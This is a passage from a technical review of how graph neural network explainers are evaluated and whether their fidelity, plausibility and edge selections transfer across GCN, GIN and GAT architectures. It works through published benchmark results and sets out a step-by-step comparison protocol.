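Fidelity needs no known motif, because it compares the explanation with the model's own output. Longa and colleagues rescale each mask so that its weights run from 0 to 1, then average over their 99 cuts of the graph, at thresholds $t_k = k/100$:

$$F_{suf} = \frac{1}{99}\sum_{k=1}^{99}\big(g(G) - g(G_{\exp}(t_k))\big), \qquad F_{com} = \frac{1}{99}\sum_{k=1}^{99}\big(g(G) - g(G \setminus G_{\exp}(t_k))\big)$$

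Here $g$ is the predicted probability of the class being explained, $G_{\exp}(t_k)$ is the part of the graph that passes the threshold, and $G \setminus G_{\exp}(t_k)$ is the rest. Sufficiency, $F_{suf}$, is the probability lost when only the explanation remains, so low values are good. Comprehensiveness, $F_{com}$, is the probability lost when the explanation is gone, so high values are good. For graph classification, Longa and colleagues combine them into an F1 score:

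$$F_{f1} = 2\,\frac{(1-F_{suf})\,F_{com}}{(1-F_{suf}) + F_{com}}$$

With a sufficiency loss of 0.1 and a comprehensiveness of 0.7, the score is $2 \cdot 0.9 \cdot 0.7 / (0.9 + 0.7) = 0.79$. If comprehensiveness were 0.2, the score would fall to 0.33.

A correct explanation can have low comprehensiveness if the graph contains the same evidence twice. For example, if a molecule has two nitro groups and either is enough for the prediction, removing one doesn't change the prediction. An explanation that includes only one group then has a comprehensiveness near 0 and a poor F1 score.

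The thresholds also make fidelity depend on how the weights are spread. Suppose a model gives a probability of 1 when nodes $a$ and $b$ are both present and 0.5 otherwise. If a mask gives $a$ a weight of 1 and $b$ a weight of 0.9, $b$ is removed at nine of the 99 thresholds, so the sufficiency loss is 0.05. If $b$ has a weight of 0.2 instead, it is removed at 79 thresholds and the loss is 0.40. Both masks can rank the nodes identically. An explainer that ranks nodes equally well on two architectures but produces more uneven weights on one of them would therefore appear not to transfer.

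### Why a sufficiency score of 0.6 can be good

Longa and colleagues do not use comprehensiveness for node classification, since removing the explanation could remove the very node whose label it explains. They report sufficiency alone, on a reversed scale:

$$F'_{suf} = \frac{n_c}{2n_c - 1}\,(1 - F_{suf})$$

where $n_c$ is the number of classes. An explanation that exactly preserves the prediction has $F_{suf} = 0$, so it scores $n_c/(2n_c-1)$ and not 1.

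| Classes | Explanation reduces the model to guessing | Explanation exactly preserves the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.57 |

The middle column is for a model that gives one class probability 1 on the full graph and gives every class the same probability on the explanation. To score 1, an explanation would have to raise the probability of the right class from $1/n_c$ to 1. If the model already gives that class a probability close to 1 on the full graph, an explanation can raise it almost no further, so it cannot score much above the value in the last column.

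This scale changes how some published results should be read. On Shapes, a node-classification dataset with four classes, PGExplainer on the GCN reached a fidelity of 0.8 for one class and 0.7 for another. Longa and colleagues describe the other very plausible explanations as low in fidelity, at most 0.6 to 0.7 depending on the class. By their formula, a score of 0.6 means that the model assigns the right class 0.05 more probability when given the explanation than when given the full graph. The scale also means that node-classification scores cannot be compared directly between datasets with different numbers of classes, or with the F1 scores for graph classification.

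### When the planted motif is the wrong answer

Plausibility is a fair test of an explainer only if the model uses the planted motif. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) warned in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* that the model may not. Khan and Mobaraki, in *Interpretability Methods for Graph Neural Networks*, list Faber et al.'s pitfalls as bias, redundant evidence, a weak GNN and a misaligned architecture.

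Misalignment matters most for transfer. It occurs when the architecture favours evidence other than the motif, as the GESN did on BA2grid. Moving an explainer to such an architecture lowers its plausibility even if the explainer is flawless. The model may also use only part of the motif. Longa and colleagues point out that a single square is enough to identify the class in the Grid dataset, because the rest of the graph contains no squares. Suppose a GIN relies on one square, and an explainer gives that square's four nodes a weight of 1 and every other node 0. Four of the grid's nine nodes then rank above all the nodes outside the grid, and the other five tie with those outside nodes. This explanation is perfect, but its plausibility is only $4/9 + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 5/9 = 0.72$.

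The house motif in Shapes has the same problem. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) reports that the square or the triangle inside the house leads to the correct prediction about as reliably as the whole house. The paper proposes searching for the smallest adequate motif separately for each trained GNN. This takes more work but is probably worth it when comparing architectures, since a GCN and a GIN may need different parts of the house.

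A biased model predicts one class by default when it detects no evidence for another, so the graph contains nothing for an explainer to find for the default class. On House-Color, where networks must distinguish blue houses from green ones, Longa and colleagues found that explanations scored well for only one of the two classes, and which one varied between networks. If a test compares a GCN with a GIN on blue houses alone, one network may therefore have learned that class while the other assigns it by default.

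A weak GNN may have learned nothing that resembles the motif. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) adds that such a model can still predict individual labels correctly for unrelated reasons, and that on some benchmarks a random node or edge recovers the expected explanation. On those benchmarks, every explainer appears to transfer.

A quick check is to run each trained model on the motif alone. When Longa and colleagues did this on Stars, where the class depends on the number of star shapes in the graph, every model predicted "three or four stars" whether the input had one star or four. A perfectly plausible explanation would therefore have led the models to the wrong class for graphs with one or two stars, so plausibility and fidelity cannot both be high on those graphs. The result doesn't prove that the models ignored the stars, because disconnected stars are unlike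 anything in the training data.

Faber and colleagues built three datasets (infection, community and saturation) in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* to avoid these problems. The paper's published code offers only GCN and GraphConv layers, so anyone who wants to test GAT or GIN with it has to add them. Longa and colleagues adapted the infection dataset for their Infection benchmark. He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025) note that some explainers that score well on synthetic datasets are brittle on real ones, so good results on synthetic data may not carry over.

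### The test, step by step

1. Match the models. Train both architectures to the same accuracy, with the same number of layers and the same readout, and explain only graphs that both classify correctly. If accuracy differs, a poor explanation may reflect a poor model. The 95% accuracy requirement of Longa and colleagues deals with this, at the cost of removing GAT from four of their six datasets. They didn't match depth, however: on Grid-House the GCN has four layers and the GIN two. Depth can change the evidence that a network uses. Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *Relating explanations with the inductive biases of Deep Graph Networks*, found that explanations of one-layer GINs on BA2grid matched the well-connected nodes (1.00) better than the grid (0.79). With four layers the scores were 0.77 and 1.00. An unmatched comparison can therefore mistake an effect of depth for an effect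 of the layer type.

2. Train several networks per architecture, each from a different random seed, the number that determines the initial weights. Suppose three GCNs give fidelity scores of 0.74, 0.78 and 0.82, and three GINs give 0.69, 0.75 and 0.81. The averages differ by 0.03. Someone who trained one network of each type could have found the GIN ahead by 0.07 or behind by 0.13. Even with the layer type and depth fixed, Fontanesi and colleagues found that the evidence in two-layer GINs on one dataset varied with the size of the trained weights. The code for *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* repeats each experiment ten times by default. Some explainers are random too, so they need several runs per network. In Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, repeated edge explanations from GNNExplainer for node classification had a similarity of 0.96, where 1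 means identical, while the gradient methods reached 1.00.

3. Retune the explainer for each architecture, trying the same number of settings on both. Otherwise, settings chosen for GCN can make a sound method look unsuitable for GIN. With a very confident model, for instance, GNNExplainer's loss stays near zero until the mask has removed much of the evidence, so the same size penalty tends to produce a smaller mask. Fidelity on a separate set of graphs is the better guide for tuning, since a user with real data has no planted motif to tune against. It helps to report the scores with default settings as well, because many users will never change them.

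4. Use the same removal operation on both sides, and check it against distribution shift. If only the evaluation deletes edges, a GAT may score badly for the mismatch described earlier. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (2026) varies the operation independently in the explainer and in the evaluation. Cut-down graphs cause a separate problem for models with a sum readout, whose total shrinks with the number of nodes. Longa and colleagues found that even the correct motif can then have fairly low fidelity. *GInX-Eval* (2023) avoids unfamiliar inputs by retraining the model on the perturbed graphs. But the retrained model is no longer the one that the explainer explained, so its score says more about the information in the edges than about the original model.

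5. Compare explanations of equal size. The full graph preserves every prediction perfectly, as *BAGEL* (2022) notes, so larger explanations have an advantage on sufficiency. If an explainer keeps 40% of the edges on a GCN and 20% on a GIN, the GIN may score lower for that reason alone. Keeping the top 10%, 20% and 30% of edges on both models removes this advantage, along with the effect of uneven weights. SubgraphX needs an extra conversion, because it selects nodes and does not rank edges.

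6. Score random edges on each architecture, at the same size as the explanation. Suppose an explainer has a fidelity of 0.80 on both a GCN and a GIN, while random edges score 0.50 on the GCN and 0.75 on the GIN. The explainer adds 0.30 on the first and only 0.05 on the second, and without the baseline it would appear to transfer perfectly. This is a realistic concern. Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, found that random edges matched and sometimes beat established explainers on faithfulness across nine real datasets. The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) found most methods ahead of random edges, but DeepLift, which attributes a prediction to differences from a reference input, fell behind on two synthetic datasets. For methods that return connected subgraphs, a random connected subgraph is a harder and fairer baseline than scattered edges.

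7. Report differences in score as well as ranks, separately for each architecture and class. To get an overall result, Longa and colleagues keep the best-explained class for each pair of model and explainer, rank the pairs, and average the ranks. This handles default classes sensibly but hides the size of the gaps. Suppose five explainers score 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50 on a GCN. If each scores 0.01 lower on a GIN, the average ranks are 5 and 6. If each scores 0.09 lower, the ranks are exactly the same. Averaging over architectures hides even more. In the results of Nerini and colleagues, GNNExplainer's edge rankings for node classification scored 0.54 on a measure where random deletion scores 0.5, compared with 0.87 for integrated gradients. These figures pool GCN and GAT, so they cannot show whether either method transfers between the two.

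If an explainer still scores lower on the GIN after these checks, scoring the GCN's explanations on the GIN can help show why. If they score higher than the GIN's own explanations of the same size, the explainer missed a better explanation and is probably at fault. If they also score badly, the planted motif can serve as a further reference on synthetic data. *GInX-Eval* includes the true motif among its baselines, along with an inverted version that gives the motif's edges the lowest weights. If the true motif scores no better than random edges on the GIN, either the GIN doesn't rely on the motif or the fidelity measure is unreliable for that model. In either case, the explainer's low score is weak evidence against it.

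## Explanation quality on GCN, GIN and GAT models

Most of the published scores that bear on transfer come from Longa and colleagues, who ran twelve explainers on eight architectures. In graph classification, they ranked GCN as the easiest architecture to explain and GIN as the hardest, but in node classification GIN ranked first for fidelity. The individual scores are less consistent than these rankings. Some explainers lose most of their plausibility on GIN while others lose none, and the same explainer can get worse on one dataset and better on another.

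### Datasets and networks

All six datasets are synthetic, so the expected explanation for each class is available in advance.

| Dataset | What the network must work out | Useful node features | GCN layers | GIN layers | GAT reached 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Whether a random graph has a 3 × 3 grid attached | No | 3 | 2 | No |
| Grid-House | Whether it has both a grid and a house, or only one | No | 4 | 2 | No |
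| Stars | Whether it has one, two, or more than two stars | No | 3 | 2 | No |
| House-Color | Whether its single-coloured house is blue or green | Yes | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Shapes | Where a node sits in a house, if it is in one | No | 3 | 3 | No |
| Infection | How far a node is from an infected one | Yes | 2 | 2 | Yes |

The first four are graph-classification tasks and the last two are node-classification tasks. Grid contains 1,000 graphs, half of which contain a grid. The random part is smaller in those graphs so that the average number of nodes does not reveal the class. House-Color graphs have up to three houses, but only one has a uniform colour. Shapes is a single graph with 80 houses attached, and Infection is a directed graph of 1,000 nodes, 50 of them infected.

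Besides GCN, GAT and GIN, the study covers GraphSAGE (averaging neighbours), the Chebyshev network, GraphConv, MinCutPool and Set2Set. Set2Set here means GCN layers followed by a small recurrent network as the readout. The twelve explainers are plain gradients and integrated gradients, each in a node and an edge version, plus guided backpropagation, CAM, Grad-CAM, GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, SubgraphX, PGM-Explainer and RG-Explainer.

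For each dataset and architecture, Longa and colleagues looked for the simplest network with at least 95% accuracy. They made one exception, keeping MinCutPool on Grid at 92%. They explained correct predictions on the training graphs, reasoning that an explanation should reflect what the network learned in training. The paper reports only one trained network per combination, so differences of a few hundredths between architectures probably mean nothing.

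### GCN and GIN in graph classification

GIN was the hardest architecture to explain on three of the four graph datasets, for both plausibility and fidelity. On the fourth, Stars, MinCutPool was the hardest. GCN was the easiest on two datasets for plausibility and three for fidelity. Longa and colleagues found the GIN result surprising because they had used a single-layer network in each GIN layer instead of the usual MLP.

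Their ranking pools all eight architectures and does not show how large the gaps are. The averages below compare GCN and GIN using only explainers scored on both. Like the ranking, they use each explainer's score on the class it explains better.

| Dataset | Explainers | Plausibility, GCN | Plausibility, GIN | Fidelity, GCN | Fidelity, GIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 8 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
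| Grid-House | 6 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Stars | 9 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| House-Color | 7 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

GIN is clearly behind GCN on Grid and Grid-House. On Stars it is slightly behind on plausibility but ahead on fidelity, and on House-Color it is ahead on both. House-Color is the only one of the four datasets where the GCN and the GIN have the same number of layers, but it is also the only one with useful node features, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of depth and node features. Still, it would be risky to blame the GIN layer for a gap that appears only where the networks also differ in depth.

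The averages exclude explanations that Longa and colleagues discarded for being nearly constant, and they discarded far more for GIN than for GCN. Across the four datasets, their filter removed every explanation for 10 of the 40 combinations of dataset and explainer that ran on GIN, compared with 1 of 48 on GCN. Nine of those ten used CAM, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or plain node gradients, so these methods have a fair chance of producing a nearly constant mask on a GIN.

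A flat mask can still be useful, however. The filter compares the largest and smallest weights before they are rescaled to the range from 0 to 1, so it would reject a mask whose weights all lie between 0.0001 and 0.0005, even if that mask ranked every grid node above every other node. Some of GIN's missing explanations could be masks like this.

For House-Color, the scores are a better guide than the published ranking, which is hard to reproduce from them. The paper does not explain how discarded explanations affect the ranking. GIN came last for fidelity, although its average is higher than GCN's. Counting discarded explanations as the worst would lower GIN relative to GCN, but GAT should then have come last, because it lost the same three explainers as GIN and has a lower average fidelity on the remaining seven (0.44 against 0.48).

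The readout affects explanation quality about as much as the layer type does. On Grid, the GCN and Set2Set networks have the same three GCN layers and the same classifier sizes, but differ in how they combine the node vectors. Average plausibility over the eight explainers in the first row of the table falls from 0.67 on GCN to 0.51 on Set2Set, nearly as far as it falls on GIN. RG-Explainer's plausibility drops from 0.98 to 0.09. An explainer that works on a GCN may therefore not work on a network with the same layers and a different readout.

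### Which explainers lose quality on GIN

The next table gives plausibility on GCN and then on GIN, again for the better-explained class. A dash marks explanations that Longa and colleagues discarded. Random scores would average about 0.5.

| Explainer | Grid | Grid-House | Stars | House-Color |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.84 / 0.21 | 0.23 / – | 0.63 / 0.81 | 0.06 / 0.14 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.88 / 0.79 | 0.87 / – | 0.42 / – | 0.93 / 0.72 |
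| Integrated gradients (nodes) | 0.36 / 0.11 | 0.76 / 0.19 | 0.37 / 0.84 | 0.08 / 0.03 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.74 / 0.33 | 0.54 / 0.78 | 0.77 / 0.51 | 0.65 / 0.85 |
| PGExplainer | 0.41 / 0.30 | 0.80 / 0.45 | 0.58 / 0.38 | – / – |
| SubgraphX | 0.65 / 0.70 | 0.71 / 0.76 | 0.48 / 0.49 | 0.84 / 0.92 |
| RG-Explainer | 0.98 / 0.97 | 0.70 / 0.76 | 0.71 / 0.50 | 0.44 / 0.72 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.49 / 0.49 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.49 / 0.49 |

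PGExplainer declines the most consistently from GCN to GIN. It scores lower on GIN wherever it has scores for both networks, and its fidelity also falls, from 0.50 to 0.13 on Grid, from 0.78 to 0.23 on Grid-House and from 0.37 to 0.33 on Stars. In the Grid-House class with both motifs, the six explainers tested on both networks have an average fidelity of 0.56 on the GCN and 0.46 on the GIN, but without PGExplainer both averages are 0.52.

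GNNExplainer is much less predictable. On Grid it does badly on GIN by either measure, with fidelity falling from 0.58 to 0.26. On the other three datasets its fidelity is higher on GIN (0.73 against 0.57 on Grid-House, 0.79 against 0.71 on Stars, 0.69 against 0.57 on House-Color). Whether it appears to transfer to GIN therefore depends on which dataset is used to test it.

SubgraphX transfers best for plausibility, scoring slightly higher on GIN every time, although on Stars it does no better than chance on either network. On Grid, its fidelity falls from 0.59 to 0.41 on the GIN, even though it picks out the grid at least as well. The GIN could be using something other than the whole grid, or cutting the graph down could disturb the GIN more.

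PGM-Explainer's plausibility barely moves between the two networks, but only because it stays at chance level on both.

A score well below 0.5, unlike one near it, can mean that an explainer found the right nodes but ranked them in reverse. CAM scored 0.211 for the GIN on Grid, so it usually ranked grid nodes below the others. Reversing its ranking would give 0.789, which is exactly what Grad-CAM scored on the same network. The match may be a coincidence, but it would also occur if the two methods had ranked the nodes in opposite orders. In that case, CAM located the grid on the GIN but got the sign wrong, which is much easier to fix than failing to find the grid.

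The choice of class can also create a gap between networks. On Grid-House, integrated gradients scores 0.76 on the GCN for graphs with only one motif, which Longa and colleagues regard as the default class, and 0.19 on the GIN for graphs with both motifs. On graphs with both motifs, the GCN scores 0.07. For that class, the six shared explainers average 0.54 on both networks, and the plausibility gap in the earlier table disappears.

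Which architecture looks easiest to explain also depends on the explainers tested. Longa, Azzolin and colleagues tested ten explainers on Grid in *Understanding how explainers work in graph neural networks* and found the Chebyshev network easiest to explain, as measured by plausibility, with GCN second. In a later version with twelve explainers, GCN ranked first. The two additions seem to have been SubgraphX and RG-Explainer, since their best scores on Grid beat the winners in the earlier paper. Both keep their plausibility on GIN, and without them the gap between GCN and GIN on Grid would be 0.25 instead of 0.18. GIN ranked last in both versions.

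This is also a reason to be cautious about comparisons of only a few explainers. The 2022 experimental survey by Li and colleagues used GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and GraphMask, which learns which messages a network can drop. Longa and colleagues object that these three do not represent the range of available methods. On Grid, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer are among the explainers that lose quality on GIN, so a study limited to those two could easily make GIN look worse than a broader study would.

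### Node classification

On the two node-classification datasets, Longa and colleagues found that GIN was the easiest model to explain as measured by fidelity, and GraphSAGE was the easiest as measured by plausibility. The Chebyshev network was the hardest to explain on both measures. On Shapes, GCN and GIN tied for the highest fidelity.

The appendix labels its node-classification fidelity scores as F1 scores, but they are probably raw sufficiency losses, where lower is better. The study has no F1 scores for nodes, and the numbers make more sense as losses. For PGExplainer on the GCN, the entry for nodes at the base of a house is −0.35. The rescaling formula converts this to 0.77, close to the 0.8 in the paper's text. The match is weaker on Infection, where the formula gives 0.73 but the text reports a score above 0.8.

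This reading of the Shapes scores shows where GIN's advantage comes from. The averages below are for Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, node-based integrated gradients, GNNExplainer and SubgraphX.

| Position of the node | Average loss, GCN | Average loss, GIN |
|---|---|---|
| Outside any house | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| Middle of a house | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Base of a house | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Top of the roof | 0.49 | 0.44 |

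Each network has one class that it still predicts after almost any cut to the graph. This class is "outside any house" for the GCN and "base of a house" for the GIN. For nodes in that class, a poor explanation preserves the prediction about as well as a good one. On base nodes in the GIN, plain gradients have a plausibility of 0.00, meaning they rank every house node below every other node, yet their sufficiency loss is −0.10. GNNExplainer has a plausibility of 0.86 and a loss of −0.09.

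The ranking keeps only the best class for each explainer, so it mostly compares these two fallback classes, if it includes the class of nodes outside the houses. The appendix reports scores for that class, but the paper's discussion leaves it out. GIN's first place for fidelity is therefore weak evidence that explainers capture its reasoning especially well. GIN still has lower losses for middle and top nodes, though the difference for top nodes is small.

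The plausibility scores on Shapes support transfer better. Grad-CAM's best score rises from 0.61 on the GCN to 0.90 on the GIN, and GNNExplainer's rises from 0.81 to 0.97. PGExplainer is again the exception, since it scores 0.96 on the GCN but all its explanations on the GIN were discarded.

The Infection dataset provides less evidence than its size suggests, because infected nodes make up exactly 5% of the graph and a network could reach 95% accuracy while misclassifying all of them. The GCN passed the accuracy threshold with 95.1% and the GIN with 95.2%, so their scores for infected nodes may be based on very few correct predictions. GNNExplainer has no scores for the GIN on this dataset because the filter discarded its masks. Longa and colleagues nevertheless name GIN with GNNExplainer as the best pair overall for fidelity in node classification, a result that must come from Shapes alone.

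### The evidence on GAT

GAT met the accuracy threshold only on House-Color and Infection, which are also the only datasets with useful node features. This fits the GAT layer's inability to count identical neighbours. Nerini and colleagues trained a GAT on a version of Shapes in which every node has its own identifying feature, and it classified 87% of nodes correctly, compared with 81% for their GCN. GAT is therefore missing from most of the comparison more because of the choice of datasets than because of any general weakness in the architecture. As a result, everything Longa and colleagues report about explaining GATs comes from two networks.

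On House-Color, explainers did at least as well on the GAT as on the GCN. The seven explainers with scores on all three networks average 0.61 for plausibility on the GAT, 0.55 on the GIN and 0.50 on the GCN. GNNExplainer gives the clearest contrast:

| Network | Plausibility, blue | Plausibility, green | Fidelity, blue | Fidelity, green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| GIN | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
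| GAT | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

The GCN scores lowest for plausibility in both classes. The GAT has higher fidelity than the GCN on blue houses but not on green ones. The gap between the two measures is wider for CAM, which has a plausibility of 0.87 and a fidelity of 0.15 on blue houses in the GAT. CAM marks the right house, but the GAT's prediction does not follow from the marked nodes in the way the fidelity test requires.

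Longa and colleagues say GAT is the only architecture that no explainer could explain well for either class of House-Color. The fidelity scores partly support this, since the highest for GAT is 0.63. The researchers suggest that attention depends heavily on node features, while the explainers they studied do not work on features. This reason is less convincing, because gradient methods start from the node features, and the 0.63 comes from one of them, node-based integrated gradients.

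On Infection, some explainers have similar plausibility scores across the three architectures for nodes within two steps of an infected one. Integrated gradients score 0.72 on the GCN, 0.73 on the GIN and 0.79 on the GAT. Grad-CAM scores 0.81 on the GCN and 0.64 on the other two. Plain gradients score far higher on the GAT (0.67) than on the other two (0.23 and 0.22). GNNExplainer and SubgraphX score 0.50 on every network where they have a score, so they did not find the infection paths on any of them.

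Fidelity barely distinguishes between explainers for the GAT on this dataset. For the same class, seven of the eight explainers with a score have a sufficiency loss of 0.77 or 0.78, regardless of their plausibility. The GAT's output seems to change in nearly the same way when much of the graph is removed, no matter which part is missing.

Nerini and colleagues offer some indirect evidence on larger and more realistic graphs. They trained two-layer GCNs and GATs, tuned each separately, and explained 100 predictions per task and dataset with eight explainers. Their published scores average over both architectures, but the spreads limit how far the two can differ, because the averages of two equal-sized groups can be at most two standard deviations of the pooled scores apart.

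For node classification, integrated gradients scored 0.87 ± 0.08 on edges, plain gradients 0.68 ± 0.06, and GNNExplainer 0.54 ± 0.12. If these spreads cover models and datasets together, the GCN and GAT averages differ by at most 0.16 for integrated gradients, 0.12 for plain gradients, and 0.24 for GNNExplainer. A collapse like CAM's on Grid is therefore unlikely for the gradient methods, but scores could still be moderately lower or higher on GAT.

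### Explaining a GCN with a tool developed on GIN

GNN-SubNet is built on GNNExplainer and looks for groups of interacting proteins that a graph neural network uses to recognise disease. Its developers tested it only on GIN, so it can be used to test transfer in the opposite direction, from GIN to GCN. For a bachelor's thesis at Delft, *Influence of graph neural network architecture on explainability of protein-protein interaction networks*, Janczak (2024) ran it on GIN, GCN and GraphSAGE networks trained on kidney cancer data. The patients' graphs have the same proteins and interactions and differ only in their node features. Janczak trained each architecture ten times and scored the explanations with metrics from *BAGEL*, the benchmark by Rathee and colleagues.

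The main metric, RDT-fidelity, measures how often the prediction stays the same when random values replace the features of unimportant nodes. Validity+ measures how much the prediction changes when baseline values replace the features of important nodes. Janczak rescales Validity+ so that the best score is 1, which means the network does no better than random guessing. The table gives averages and standard deviations over the ten runs.

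| Measure | GIN | GCN | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 0.69 ± 0.12 | 0.61 ± 0.09 | 0.87 ± 0.03 |
| RDT-fidelity | 0.88 ± 0.10 | 0.77 ± 0.04 | 0.90 ± 0.10 |
| Rescaled Validity+ | 0.58 ± 0.26 | 0.75 ± 0.13 | 0.74 ± 0.10 |

Janczak concludes that GNN-SubNet generalises well across architectures. The RDT-fidelity scores suggest some loss from GIN to GCN, but GraphSAGE, which was also new to the tool, scored as high as GIN. Validity+ scores were better for GCN and GraphSAGE than for GIN.

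These results are hard to interpret because some GIN and GCN runs ended with a network that gave every patient the same answer and so had an accuracy of 0.5. Adding noise never changes such a network's prediction, so any explanation gets a perfect RDT-fidelity. The rescaled Validity+ would be 0, because replacing the important features changes nothing. A few constant networks among the ten GINs would raise the average RDT-fidelity, lower the average Validity+ and widen the spread of Validity+, which is the pattern in the table. Excluding those runs would give a fairer comparison.

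Janczak also reports that GIN gives the most concise explanations, with a sparsity score of 0.034 against 0.025 for GCN. Janczak defines sparsity as the entropy of the mask and treats a higher score as more concise, but entropy normally rises as importance spreads over more nodes. Until it is clear whether a higher score means a more or less concise explanation, this result is not evidence for or against either architecture.

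### Using explanations to train new networks

Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, judge explanations by their usefulness in training. They train a network with a penalty on its gradients at nodes outside the explanation, which pushes it to rely on the nodes inside. They then test it on graphs that differ from the training graphs in some property, such as molecular weight. The score is the percentage change in balanced accuracy compared with a network trained without the penalty:

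$$\text{EGS} = \frac{\text{Perf}(\text{guided}) - \text{Perf}(\text{unguided})}{\text{Perf}(\text{unguided})} \times 100\%$$

If the explanation contains the true cause of the label, the guided network should perform better on unfamiliar graphs. Zhang and colleagues trained 11,200 networks using four architectures (GCN, GAT, GIN and GraphSAGE), eight explainers, two synthetic datasets and two molecule datasets. For each training set they report the best result among the test sets, so the scores are somewhat optimistic.

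Zhang and colleagues compare the architectures directly using the true explanations, not the output of explainers. GAT had the largest and most consistent gains, reaching 10.6% on one synthetic split. GIN lost accuracy on two of the four splits of a dataset where molecules in the positive class contain fluoride and carbonyl groups. They suggest that the annotations may be incomplete, or that the guidance may conflict with how a GIN aggregates information from neighbouring nodes.

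This result agrees only superficially with the low rank of GIN in Longa and colleagues. Here even the annotated explanation did not help the GIN, so an explainer did not cause the poor result. The favourable result for GAT is limited in the same way. It means that a GAT can make good use of a correct explanation during training, not that an explainer can find one in a trained GAT.

Zhang and colleagues also trained GATs on the explainers' output. On a version of MUTAG with 4,592 molecules, split by molecular weight, most explainers improved accuracy on unfamiliar molecules, though by less than the true explanations did. One explainer, which multiplies each input by its gradient, made the GAT worse on two of the four splits. Nerini and colleagues recommend this method as the best default, based on their results with GCNs and GATs. Both results can be right, because an explanation may faithfully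 describe what a network uses even when the network uses a pattern that does not hold for new molecules.

On one of the synthetic datasets, where the motif is a triangle, many explainers scored exactly zero. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to their own procedure, which reduces each explainer's output to its most common connected fragment and then marks every occurrence of that fragment. The fragment was often a three-node path, which occurs throughout the graph, so the procedure marked every node as important and the penalty had nothing to apply to. Those zeros are therefore not evidence that the explainers failed on GAT.

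## Agreement between explanations of different architectures

Two explanations can score equally well and still select different edges. For a chemist who replaces a GCN with a GIN, this may matter more than a small change in fidelity, because a fragment highlighted for only one network is hard to present as a fact about the molecule. The few studies that measure overlap between explanations of different architectures mostly find it modest. However, some explainers produce explanations that differ almost as much between two runs on the same network.

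### The Jaccard coefficient

The usual measure of agreement is the Jaccard coefficient, which divides the number of edges that two explanations share by the number that appear in at least one of them:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Identical explanations score 1, and explanations with no edge in common score 0. If both contain $k$ edges and share $s$ of them, the score is $J = s/(2k-s)$. It drops quickly as the explanations share fewer edges. With ten edges each, sharing nine gives 0.82, seven gives 0.54 and five gives 0.33.

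The coefficient does not depend on the order of the selected edges. If the top ten edges are selected and the tenth and eleventh have nearly equal scores, a tiny change can swap them, and the coefficient falls as much as it would if the top edge had dropped out of the selection.

### Changing the network and rerunning the explainer

*GNNX-BENCH* (Kosan, Verma and colleagues, 2023) trained GCN, GAT, GIN and GraphSAGE networks on six graph-classification datasets. All the networks had three layers and a max readout, so differences in depth don't complicate the comparison as they do in the results of Longa and colleagues. For each graph, the paper compared the ten edges that an explainer scored highest on the GCN with the explainer's top ten on each of the other networks.

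Kosan and colleagues tested GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, TAGExplainer, CF² and RCExplainer. TAGExplainer trains part of its explainer without information about the prediction task. CF² and RCExplainer can look for edges that are enough to preserve a prediction, edges whose removal changes it, or a mixture of the two. Kosan and colleagues set both explainers to look only for edges that are enough to preserve the prediction.

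In a separate experiment, they ran each explainer with three seeds on one unchanged network, a GCN by default. The table combines the two experiments. Each cell gives the average agreement between reruns, followed by the agreement of the GCN's explanations with the GAT's and then with the GIN's.

| Dataset | PGExplainer | TAGExplainer | CF² | RCExplainer | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
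| Mutagenicity | 0.69 / 0.63 / 0.65 | 0.76 / 0.24 / 0.25 | 0.77 / 0.52 / 0.47 | 0.72 / 0.56 / 0.52 | 0.47 / 0.43 / 0.42 |
| Proteins | 0.42 / 0.22 / 0.47 | 0.50 / 0.45 / 0.41 | 0.34 / 0.28 / 0.28 | 0.88 / 0.37 / 0.41 | 0.28 / 0.28 / 0.28 |
| MUTAG | 0.52 / 0.57 / 0.58 | 0.50 / 0.60 / 0.65 | 0.79 / 0.58 / 0.56 | 0.88 / 0.47 / 0.76 | 0.57 / 0.55 / 0.57 |
| IMDB-B | 0.70 / 0.48 / 0.45 | 0.61 / 0.44 / 0.35 | 0.32 / 0.17 / 0.23 | 0.73 / 0.30 / 0.33 | 0.18 / 0.17 / 0.17 |
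| AIDS | 0.86 / 0.81 / 0.85 | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.85 / 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.96 / 0.81 / 0.85 | 0.80 / 0.80 / 0.80 |
| NCI1 | 0.59 / 0.39 / 0.41 | 0.72 / 0.45 / 0.17 | 0.60 / 0.37 / 0.38 | 0.79 / 0.49 / 0.53 | 0.44 / 0.37 / 0.38 |

Reruns of GNNExplainer on Mutagenicity suggest that most of the disagreement between its explanations of different architectures is also present when the model stays the same. Two runs on the same GCN agree at 0.46 to 0.47, and runs on different architectures agree at 0.42 to 0.43. In both cases, the explanations share about six edges out of ten. These results are at odds with Kosan and colleagues, who conclude that stability across architectures is the hardest kind to achieve and attribute this to the different ways the networks aggregate messages.

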